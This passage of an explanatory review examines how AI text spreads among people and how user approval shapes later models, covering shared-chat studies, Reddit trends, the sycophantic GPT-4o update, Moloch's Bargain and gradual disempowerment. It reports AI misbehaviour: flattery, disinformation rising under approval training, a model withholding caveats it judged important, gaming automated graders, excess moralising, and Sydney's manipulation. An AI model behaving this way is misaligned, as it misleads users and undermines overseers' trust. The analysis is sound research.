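More polished text wasn't always more appealing. Readers found the relayed emotional posts much less genuine and were less inclined to like or react to them. Willingness to share rose from 2.20 to 2.80 for the calm post and didn't change for the intense one. The relayed sweetener texts didn't make people more inclined to use sweeteners, so credibility and sharing can rise without a matching effect on behaviour.

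### A calibrated statement on its way through a model

A real message is unlikely to pass through 100 models, but a single paraphrase may cause much of the distortion. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times, most of the change in scientific findings came at the first step, but radiology statements kept changing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology statements more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Doctors' reports contained about three times as many markers of doubt per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models may have had more doubt to remove.

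None of these studies started from a chatbot's calibrated answer, so any conclusion about AI content is partly an inference. But from the second step of every chain, the models were rewriting a model's text. The scientific results suggest that an AI answer, already in a model's style, may change less than a human text when another model rewrites it. The radiology results suggest that this won't protect every kind of hedge. A model trained to win over audiences might also behave differently from the general-purpose models in these tests.

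Users can ask a model to preserve the certainty of the original text. In Belem's tests on scientific findings, when this request was added to other instructions about accuracy, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty. Even if these changes cancel out on average, they can leave readers too confident in some findings and too doubtful of others.

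The invented chatbot from the first section, which gave 80 flat answers and 20 hedged ones, shows why. Suppose another model rewrites all 100, removing the hedge from half of the hedged answers and adding one to a fifth of the flat answers. These rates match the low end of Belem's ranges for scientific findings, although certainty can change without adding or removing a whole hedge.

| | Flat answers | Share of them that are right | Hedged answers | Share of them that are right |
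|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 80 | 98% | 20 | 60% |
| After the rewrite | 74 | 93% | 26 | 83% |

The rewritten set contains more hedges than the original, but readers can infer much less from them about an answer's accuracy. The gap in accuracy between unhedged and hedged answers has shrunk from 38 percentage points to about 10, and people who share the rewritten answers can't restore it without going back to the originals. The higher number of hedges is therefore poor evidence that the model made the answers more cautious.

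## What people have been observed to share and copy from AI

Screenshots on social media are a poor guide to what chatbots usually write, because somebody chose to post every one of them. Suppose a share d of all AI answers are dramatic, and people post dramatic answers k times as readily as dull ones. By the selection formula from the first section, the dramatic share of posted answers is

q = dk / (dk + 1 − d)

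To use invented numbers, if 17% of posted answers are dramatic, it may be that 17% of all answers are dramatic and people have no preference, or that only 1% are and people post them about 20 times as readily. From posts alone, researchers can measure only q, the dramatic share of posted answers. They also need a sample of unshared answers to work out k, how much more readily people post dramatic ones. Similarly, if hedged answers are rare online, people may be choosing not to share them, or chatbots may seldom hedge.

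### Shared chats and ordinary logs

For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through share links. They found the links by searching the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, and compared the conversations with two earlier collections of logs.

| | ShareChat | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
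| Source of the chats | Links that users published | Users who got free access in return for their logs | Users trying out models on one website |
| Average number of turns | 4.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| User messages flagged as toxic | 2.9% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| Chatbot replies flagged as toxic | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

Shared chats are slightly less toxic than others, which suggests that people don't mainly share their most outrageous ones. Most are also rather mundane. On average across the five chatbots, about 40% of requests were for information and 12% were for technical help. This fits better with the view that sharers' goals matter most than with the view that content biases decide what spreads. People may, for example, send a link to help a colleague or show how they got a result.

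However, toxicity is only a rough measure of drama, and the gap between ShareChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M is small. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that WildChat's free access might attract people with sensitive or disallowed requests, so WildChat may be the unusual collection. ShareChat also counts each link once, however many people opened it.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how users in ShareChat and WildChat reacted to the chatbot's previous message. A language model sorted 368,644 replies into those that accepted the answer, checked it ("Are you sure?") or challenged it. Hedges had little effect on users' reactions in either collection, but refusals had a much larger one. In ShareChat, a collection of shared chats, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 2.4 times as high after a refusal as after other answers. In WildChat, it was 1.6 times as high.

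People may be more inclined to share a chat in which they argued with a refusal, which would fit the content-bias view's prediction that infuriating material is shared more. But the two collections have different users and models, and Biswas and Lin didn't test whether the gap between them had some other cause. A cleaner test would compare the shared and unshared chats of the same people on the same product. ShareChat records how many views some Perplexity conversations received, so researchers could at least check whether the hedged ones attracted fewer.

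### Three years of r/ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to identify 128 recurring topics. They set aside 42, including all those on images and video, and had a language model label every post using the remaining 86.

Dai and colleagues analysed posts but not the comments beneath them. They excluded posts with fewer than two comments, and otherwise used votes and comment counts only as weights when the software looked for topics. The study therefore shows what people considered worth posting, which the researchers call "postworthiness", but not which posts other people liked or passed on.

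| Topic | Share of posts, January 2023 | Share of posts, November 2025 (or peak) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Censorship or content policy | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| False or fabricated information | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) |
| Long poetic texts written by AI | 1.0% | 6.8% (April 2025) |

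Posts about therapy and attachment began to increase around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Poetic texts and posts about AI consciousness began to increase around 30 July 2024, when OpenAI released a new voice mode. The statistical model allowed trends to change direction only on the dates of 12 releases, so it would have placed a change on one of those dates even if something else had caused it. Dai and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the releases caused the changes.

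The poetic texts are the closest thing in these data to copied AI output. They peaked in the same month that Adele Lopez saw a jump in cases of spiral personas, which gives her timeline some independent support.

Emotional and social topics grew while practical ones shrank, as the content-bias view would predict. But posts about programming could have declined without readers finding them dull. Dai and colleagues suggest that programming with ChatGPT had become routine, or that people had moved to specialist forums. Both explanations depend on what posters thought their audience would find new or useful, so they better fit the view based on sharers' goals.

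For emotional use, there is a rough estimate of the unshared material. Dai and colleagues cite an OpenAI working paper which found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. About 3.5% of the forum's posts over the three years were about therapy or companionship. With these figures, the formula gives a k of about 1.9, so people would post about such exchanges nearly twice as readily as about others. The estimate is crude, because one attached user may send thousands of messages and write a single post, but it suggests a much weaker preference than one would expect from the most striking screenshots.

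The study lists no topic about hedged answers under everyday use, adoption or emotional engagement. Complaints about censorship and content policy made up about one post in 18 at both the start and the end of the period, more than posts about false information. Because we don't know how often ChatGPT refused, we can't tell whether people post refusals more readily than errors.

### An invented precedent and a colder chatbot

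Individual cases can't establish rates either, but they show how people present AI behaviour to others. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) lists evidence, humour and commentary among the common reasons for posting a screenshot of someone else's post. A screenshot of a chatbot can serve all these purposes.

One of the best-known AI errors comes from the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023 a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up. Biswas and Lin still retold the story at the start of their 2026 paper. The lawyers presented the AI's output as legal authority to win a case. Later tellers repeat the error as a warning to check sources, so the story has mainly spread a norm of using AI cautiously. This change of purpose fits the view that explains sharing by the sharers' goals. A content bias may also have helped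 the story spread, since it is about professionals getting into trouble, while the invented decisions were presumably no more interesting than real ones.

Complaints about too much restraint can also spread. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o went viral because it flattered users heavily, and OpenAI withdrew it. In August the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found cold. Posts on r/ChatGPT rose from an average of 125 a day to about 700 in the week after the release, and 27% of them complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least 30% of these complaints involved emotional attachment or support.

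OpenAI had consulted experts on how GPT-5 should respond to people in emotional difficulty, so some of its coldness was probably intended as care. Few of the users who complained seem to have seen it that way. Some objected to emotional limits on the model, and others wrote about their missing conversations as if they were grieving. The content-bias view predicts that people will post about grief and social ties. But users were also protesting to a company that could reverse its decision, which it did within days.

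There were 1,332 complaints that week. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so that was about two per million. The complaints don't show what most users thought, and many may have had no strong opinion or preferred the new model. The case of the lawyers also doesn't show how often chatbots invent court decisions, or how often lawyers catch them.

### AI-made posts on X

Field studies of AI-made posts have mostly examined pictures and videos that people generated and posted. These studies usually focus on misinformation because X's Community Notes, where users write and rate corrections, often identify posts as AI-made.

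Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 82,076 misleading posts that had a note other users had rated helpful. The notes identified 6,024 of these posts as AI-made.

| | AI-made misleading posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Negative in tone | 61% | 72% |
| Positive in tone | 12% | 10% |
| About entertainment | 19% | 10% |
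| About health | 4% | 11% |
| Hard to believe | 77% | 62% |
| Average followers of the account | 596,041 | 881,884 |

AI-made posts received 17% more reposts and 48% more likes on average. After controls for tone, topic, type of media, followers and other factors, the differences were 16% and 19%. The AI-made posts were less negative and came from smaller accounts, so neither a negative tone nor a large following explains their advantage.

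Across all the posts, though, tone affected reposting much as the content-bias view predicts. Negative posts got 26.5% more reposts than neutral ones, and positive posts got about 14% more. X displayed negative posts slightly less often than neutral ones, so the extra reposts of negative posts didn't come from extra exposure. Posts that the researchers' language model rated as more harmful also got more reposts but fewer likes, which suggests that people pass on alarming material without necessarily approving of it.

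Drolsbach and colleagues found that posts that were easier to believe got fewer likes. In experiments by Heath and colleagues, by contrast, people preferred to pass on urban legends they found plausible. Many AI-made pictures may work as jokes, which don't need to be believable, and people may repost them to join in the fun. This would fit Acerbi's account of posting, but Drolsbach and colleagues had no data on posters' motives.

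This study has the same sampling problem. A post entered the data only if someone wrote a note on it and others rated the note helpful. If a dull AI-made picture is less likely to get a note than a dull false claim about politics, the AI-made posts in the sample will be more popular than AI-made posts in general.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) removes one of these filters by including posts whose notes had not won agreement. It covers more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with misleading images or videos, and counts a post as viral if its total of reposts, likes and replies was in the top 1% for the month. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common among viral video posts as among all video posts. Real pictures with false captions were slightly less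 common among viral posts, at 0.91 times their overall share.

But "viral" here probably means "much liked". The posts in the study by Drolsbach and colleagues had 823 million likes and 115 million reposts, so likes would dominate any count of total engagement. Chrysidis and colleagues also found that AI-made posts got fewer reposts and replies relative to their likes than miscaptioned posts did. People seem to enjoy AI-made pictures more than they argue about them or pass them on.

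AI-written text doesn't consistently get more engagement than human-written text. *@GrokSet* (2026) compared replies by Grok, the chatbot built into X, with human posts in the same conversations and found that Grok's got about 8% fewer likes, though they may have come later in the conversation, when fewer people were reading. But *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that appeals for donations got slightly more engagement when a language model had written them. These comparisons don't separate cautious AI content from confident AI content.

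### What people did with AI suggestions

An experiment can record which AI output people ignore as well as which they use. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five on a discussion site built for the study. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one tool that provided either a chat assistant, opening lines for a comment, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies.

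All four tools made comments longer, and the chat assistant raised the average from 19 words to 29. People who had the assistant or the ready-made replies said that AI would make them more likely to join online discussions. But every tool also increased the number of dislikes, and in groups with the chat assistant or the opening lines, participants rated comments as less informative and lower in quality. A tool can therefore lead people to post more AI-influenced text while making that text less welcome.

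The ready-made replies came in agreeing, neutral and disagreeing versions. Of the 1,197 replies that participants selected, 49% agreed with the comment they answered, 30% were neutral and 21% disagreed. If the tool offered the three versions equally often, these figures show a preference for agreement. Agreeing replies made up a larger share of selections on basic income (51%) than on cats and dogs (43%).

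A bias towards conflict or negativity would predict the opposite result. The sharers' goal of getting along with four strangers explains this result better. It doesn't show how readily people would share hedged replies, because a neutral reply can be completely confident. People might also choose differently when posting to their political allies.

Few participants copied the chat assistant word for word. Only 13–16% of comments shared wording with its answers, though participants sent it more than three prompts per round. Searching public posts for chatbot text would miss most of this influence.

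### ChatGPT's words in human speech

People can also pick up an AI's style without deciding to share anything. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for this in speech because people talking freely can't paste in a chatbot's words as writers can. In a later, larger version of the study, they analysed 824,634 podcast episodes after using software to filter out scripted ones.

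To find words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, researchers had OpenAI's models edit human texts and measured which words became more common. "Delve" came at or near the top, along with "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous".

A rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have continued an existing trend. To account for this, the researchers built a comparison series from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that their combined use tracked that of "delve" before the release. The earlier trend can't explain a gap that appears between the two afterwards. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above the comparison 13 to 18 months after the release. It was about 30% above in education and business podcasts, though the education result could be chance, and slightly below in sports podcasts.

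The researchers checked this result in two further ways. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their own comparison series. When they pretended that ChatGPT had been released on one of 28 earlier dates, they found no such rise.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with an AI that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

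None of the seven content biases in the earlier table of predictions favours "delve" over "explore". Yakura and colleagues suggest that such words appeal to people because they sound sophisticated, which would be another content bias. But "mug" is no more sophisticated than "cup", and since the AI's word was chosen at random, any difference in the words' appeal should cancel out. Repeated exposure to a word seems to be enough for people to copy it. The content-bias view may still be right about which stories people retell, but it leaves out this effect of exposure.

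The view based on sharers' goals doesn't explain the rise either, because hardly anyone knew they were copying. It better explains why the use of "delve" fell from mid-2024. By the last six months of data, its use was 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business ones. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, so speakers may have avoided it to protect their reputation. But OpenAI's newer models had also begun to remove "delve" when editing, which could have pushed its use below the old level even if no one worried about how they sounded. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed common.

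Hedging phrases could spread by the same route. If a chatbot writes "it depends" or "the evidence is mixed" in thousands of private conversations, its users may start to say so more often, even if nobody posts those answers. They might also stop using a phrase if it came to sound like a chatbot. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to words such as "typically" and "likely", once they had established which hedges chatbots use more than people do.

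## Whether popularity with audiences changes later models

Podcasters picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, and people can influence AI models in turn. AI companies collect ratings, read complaints and train new models on text from the web. If people reward flat, confident or flattering replies, later models may write more of them, even in conversations that nobody shares.

### Three routes from approval to behaviour

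Popularity with users affects later models most directly through training on ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. People rate individual answers in private, so their ratings show whether they approve of an answer, not whether they would share it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, so a change in what raters reward can reach users within months.

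A slight preference takes several rounds of training to have much effect. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers flatter the user and that a flattering answer beats a plain one 60% of the time. If the company trains the model on the winner of each pair, 11.8% of the winners will be flattering. If the model learns that proportion exactly and the company repeats the process, the share reaches 43% after ten rounds.

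Product choices can change model behaviour faster. A company decides which version of a model to release, what standing instructions to give it and when to retire it, so users' reactions can influence which models and settings stay in use. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that GPT-5.3 Instant came out on 3 March 2026 and that by 16 March the company was changing it to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In January, OpenAI had shortened the time one model spent thinking because users preferred faster responses.

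The slowest route is through published text, which companies collect to train new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, gives June as the model's knowledge cutoff. A popular post would therefore have needed at least two months to influence it. Anthropic also removes duplicates from its training data, so a post that a million people repost might count only once, while a thousand differently worded articles about it could all count. This route may therefore favour AI behaviour that people write about over behaviour that they only repost.

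### Training models to please a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the first route on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

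The audience was a third model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what every character thought. It minimises

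loss = −log P(winning message) − λ × Σ log P(thoughts of character i)

with λ set to 1, which means that the model improves by making both the winning message and the characters' comments more probable.

GPT-4o checked the messages for five faults. The table gives two figures for after training, the first for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
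|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% / 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% / 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.69% / 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% / 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |

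Behaviour got worse in nine of the ten before-and-after comparisons. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled under text feedback. Those posts beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time, 7.5 points above an even split. But Llama's posts also became more popular under text feedback, by 2.4 points, while their disinformation fell. The two models' disinformation levels started 6.1 points apart and ended 0.7 points apart. This might mean that this audience favours a moderate amount of embellishment, but two models are too few to tell.

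The abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it is because it pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

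The falsehoods also can't explain most of the gains. After text feedback, about three more of every hundred Qwen posts contained disinformation. Even if those posts had won every contest instead of half, they would have added only about 1.6 points to the win rate, unless GPT-4o missed many other falsehoods. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half under rejection fine-tuning, while its win rate hardly changed. The audience probably rewarded something else, such as vividness or detail, and the falsehoods were a side effect.

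In one example, a news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The model's post kept "at least 78" after rejection fine-tuning, but gave the death toll as 80 after text feedback. The simulated readers saw the posts but not the article, so they had no reason to punish the change.

### What a simulated audience can show

El and Zou tested real people on only one task and one model. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted human preference well in this case.

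But misrepresentation rose by only a third of a percentage point in this case, so the result shows that people preferred the trained model's pitches, not that they preferred deceptive ones. The study did not test whether people like the Qwen posts in which disinformation nearly tripled.

Simulated audiences are useful for showing that a side effect can occur. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful, yet training on approval alone increased falsehoods in most cases. Comparing these models with one trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase came from the audience's preferences and how much from the extra training itself.

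A simulation can't establish how strongly real audiences reward a fault, because the characters' tastes are GPT-4o mini's version of human tastes. The model had made up the detail that the smartwatch case was silicone, but the characters never bought the case, so they couldn't return it or warn a friend. On the view that track record decides what spreads, such feedback gives honest systems an advantage. The characters also chose between messages without passing any on, so the experiment measured approval but not sharing.

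### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case with real users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of the model's memory of past chats, fresher training data, and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

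Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reaction and launched the model, which it later described as the wrong decision.

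Users' approval therefore counted twice, in training and in the decision to launch. Both times, it reflected how people felt about replies they had just read, before they could find out whether the advice was good.

OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day, and by then the flattery had become a public joke. Public reaction seems to have helped end a behaviour that private ratings had helped produce. This fits the view that sharers' goals matter, since someone may enjoy a chatbot's compliment and still gain more from mocking it publicly. However, the people who mocked the flattery may not have been the ones who enjoyed it.

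OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good. These promises would limit how much users' approval affects training and launches, but the company would still judge how much influence is too much.

### What users asked for next

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers after the protests of August 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said the company would watch how many people used it when deciding how long to keep it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update to the model, so the protesters weren't asking for that version back.

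OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that some customers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and that their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Free users couldn't choose it, so its share among those who could was higher, but this was still a small group to have influenced the defaults and settings of later models. After OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, some users set up their own versions through the company's API.

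In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a less cautious model, with fewer refusals, caveats and moralising introductions, and said that this directly reflected user feedback. In one of its examples, someone asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The older model begins with a long explanation of what it can't help with, while the newer one asks for the weight and speed of the arrow.

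The new model used fewer caveats and also hallucinated less in OpenAI's tests on subjects such as medicine and law. Its hallucination rate was 26.8% lower than that of earlier models with web search and 19.7% lower without it. Dropping needless hedges can improve calibration, but the announcement doesn't report whether the remaining caveats were attached to the answers most likely to be wrong. The update also reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so OpenAI was moving towards plain statements by cutting both hedging and overemphasis. In experiments on trust, plain wording often did better than either hedged or emphatic wording.

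### How recent models score

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic and hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In September, it found its newest model less sycophantic overall than earlier ones. If developers simply gave audiences what they liked, each new model should instead be more flattering than the last.

The September tests covered Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. An older Claude model ran it through about 4,100 simulated investigations and scored its behaviour.

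| Behaviour of Mythos 5.1 | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive praise, agreement or apology | Less | Earlier Claude models |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't | Less | Earlier Claude models |
| Declining to answer factual questions | Less | Mythos 5 |
| Sticking to its own beliefs under pressure | Less | Claude models since Mythos Preview |
| Warmth and humour | Less | Mythos 5 |
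| "Wet blanket" replies, which discourage or moralise too much | More | Mythos 5 |

Warmth and moralising both moved in directions users tend to dislike, so audience pressure can't have been the only influence. The decline in sycophancy suggests that Anthropic is offsetting some of that pressure, but the evidence is indirect. The company tested its own model using another of its models as the judge, and nobody knows how sycophantic the model would have become without efforts to prevent it.

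The results on honesty are less reassuring. The fourth row comes from a test in which instructions push a model to contradict what it believes. Mythos 5.1 followed these instructions more often, for example by writing that the moon landing was fake, apparently because it judged that the request would do little harm. This has little to do with popularity, since the model is obeying whoever writes the instructions, but it would make confident falsehoods easier for users to get and post.

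The result on factual questions comes closest to measuring calibration. The test adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Mythos 5.1 answered more questions than Mythos 5, got more right and more wrong, and ended with nearly the same score. If it handled the other questions as Mythos 5 did, only about half of its extra answers were right. A calibrated model would hedge such answers heavily, but the test gives hedged and unhedged answers the same score.

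Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In conversations that monitoring had flagged, mostly with an early version of the model, the model repeatedly seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out of its reply. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened, and it found the same kinds of behaviour in earlier models. If the tool's translations are accurate, some caveats are missing because the model chose not to write them, and knowing its own uncertainty better wouldn't make such a model more candid.

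Users don't always push for a more flattering model. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra because the model is brilliant at hard problems but bad at working out what people want. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Much of the selection in training now comes from automated graders, which may reward different outputs from those any human audience would prefer. Altman has said that future releases will prioritise making the models "nice to work with", which could mean better judgement, more warmth or both.

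### Sydney in the training data

The third route is the hardest to trace. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot presented in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney became part of later models' training data. Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, easily falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

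The example is suggestive, but it has the same weakness as the evidence that spiral personas spread through training data. Bing's chatbot produced Sydney before anyone had written about the character, so later models may be able to produce it without being trained on the posts. Comparing models whose training text ends before 2023 with similar models trained on later text would help settle this.

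Even if the publicity did teach later models to imitate Sydney, few customers would see them do it. Kulveit and colleagues report that companies now usually modify their public models to prevent such imitation. Popular text may therefore add to what a model can do, while companies keep the addition out of its ordinary behaviour.

### Culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues make a much larger argument, in which AI gradually takes over the roles people play in the economy, the state and culture, and people lose influence without any sudden seizure of power. Their discussion of culture starts with Boyd and Richerson's theory. Some cultural variants, such as recipes and craft skills, spread because they help people, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Both kinds have so far needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended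 to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a successful belief could be.

AI could remove this limit if it creates, passes on and chooses between variants without people. Selection might then favour whatever AI systems can easily understand and transmit. AI could also speed up the process by testing huge numbers of messages on human audiences, which would leave societies less time to learn to resist the harmful ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt AI in these roles anyway, because it supplies patience and affection that are otherwise scarce, and because avoiding it puts people at a disadvantage once everyone else uses it to take part in culture.

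In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have richer means of expression than ever but little influence over the states around them. In the extreme outcome, people neither understand the dominant culture nor benefit from it.

The worry about ratings is that flattery spreads through training when human approval has too much influence on models. The extreme outcome arises when human approval has too little influence, so giving users' approval less weight helps with flattery but could make the extreme outcome more likely, unless some other form of human judgement replaces it.

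The argument is a chain of plausible steps without a quantitative model or data on rates. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, so it is hard to say when a culture has stopped serving them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### A model of lost variety

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models the danger that reliance on AI makes people's work too similar for a culture to keep improving. The paper distinguishes people who use AI as a complement, taking suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, from people who use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result.

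In the model, each generation tries to copy the most skilled person it can find. Learners usually fall short by an amount α, and their results vary by an amount β. A few lucky or inventive learners surpass the person they copied, and the next generation copies them. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both α and β, and that it reduces them more for substitute users.

The mathematics of the distribution they use shows why these two effects conflict. If N people all copy the same person, their skill relative to that person is, on average,

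average learner = −α + 0.58β

best learner = −α + β(ln N + 0.58)

Variation matters far more for the best learner, because β is multiplied by the logarithm of the group's size. The table applies the reductions from one of Zhong and colleagues' examples to invented starting values of α = 5 and β = 1, with a group of 1,000.

| Everyone in the group uses | α | β | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
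| No AI | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| AI as a complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| AI as a substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

The average person does best using AI as a substitute, but the group then improves only half as fast as it would without AI. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the population with people who used AI as a substitute was ahead at first, but the population with people who used AI as a complement overtook it after 18 generations.

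Agents in the model copy the habits of those who are doing better than they are. In a single mixed population, substitute use therefore takes over, although everyone would eventually gain from avoiding it. Separate groups can prevent this. When 1,000 agents were divided into three groups and learned mostly from their own members, the complement group had time to do better than the others, which then copied its habit. This is group selection, in which a practice spreads because the groups that have it do better. The protection was fragile, because with another set of values, complement use spread only when the strength of the group boundary was above about 0.9, on a scale from 0 (complete mixing) to 1 (complete isolation).

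The model makes the strong assumptions that AI's effects never change, that everyone uses the same general AI system, and that people can see who is more skilled. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical validation, although one-off experiments suggest that AI makes people's creative work more alike. They also mention that people might learn so much faster with AI that a culture advances very far before it stalls, or that new AI systems might restore the lost variety.

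Zhong and colleagues modelled skill rather than caution, but the habit of checking AI answers has a similar structure. Checking takes one person's time and keeps errors out of what everyone else learns. By analogy, the habit should last longest in professions whose members learn mainly from one another, and be less protected on an open social network. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training a variety of specialised models on different data, although boundaries also slow the spread of good practices.

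### Which links people have observed

For popularity to have a compounding effect, several links have to hold one after another.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Users approve of some model behaviour more than other behaviour | Observed in ratings and user trials |
| Training on that approval changes the model | Observed in GPT-4o, by OpenAI's account, and reproduced with simulated audiences |
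| User feedback changes which models and settings companies offer | Observed several times at OpenAI |
| Popular text about AI changes how later models behave | Plausible, but no study has isolated the effect |
| Models change how people express themselves | Observed for vocabulary |
| People who have changed in this way want more of the same from the next model | Conjecture |
| Loss of variety slows a whole culture's progress | Modelled only |
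| Harmful culture spreads without human hosts | Argued, but neither modelled nor observed |

The sixth link would turn repeated selection into a compounding loop, because each model would raise demand for the behaviour that the next one learns. Without that link, stable tastes push models in one direction only until they match what people like.

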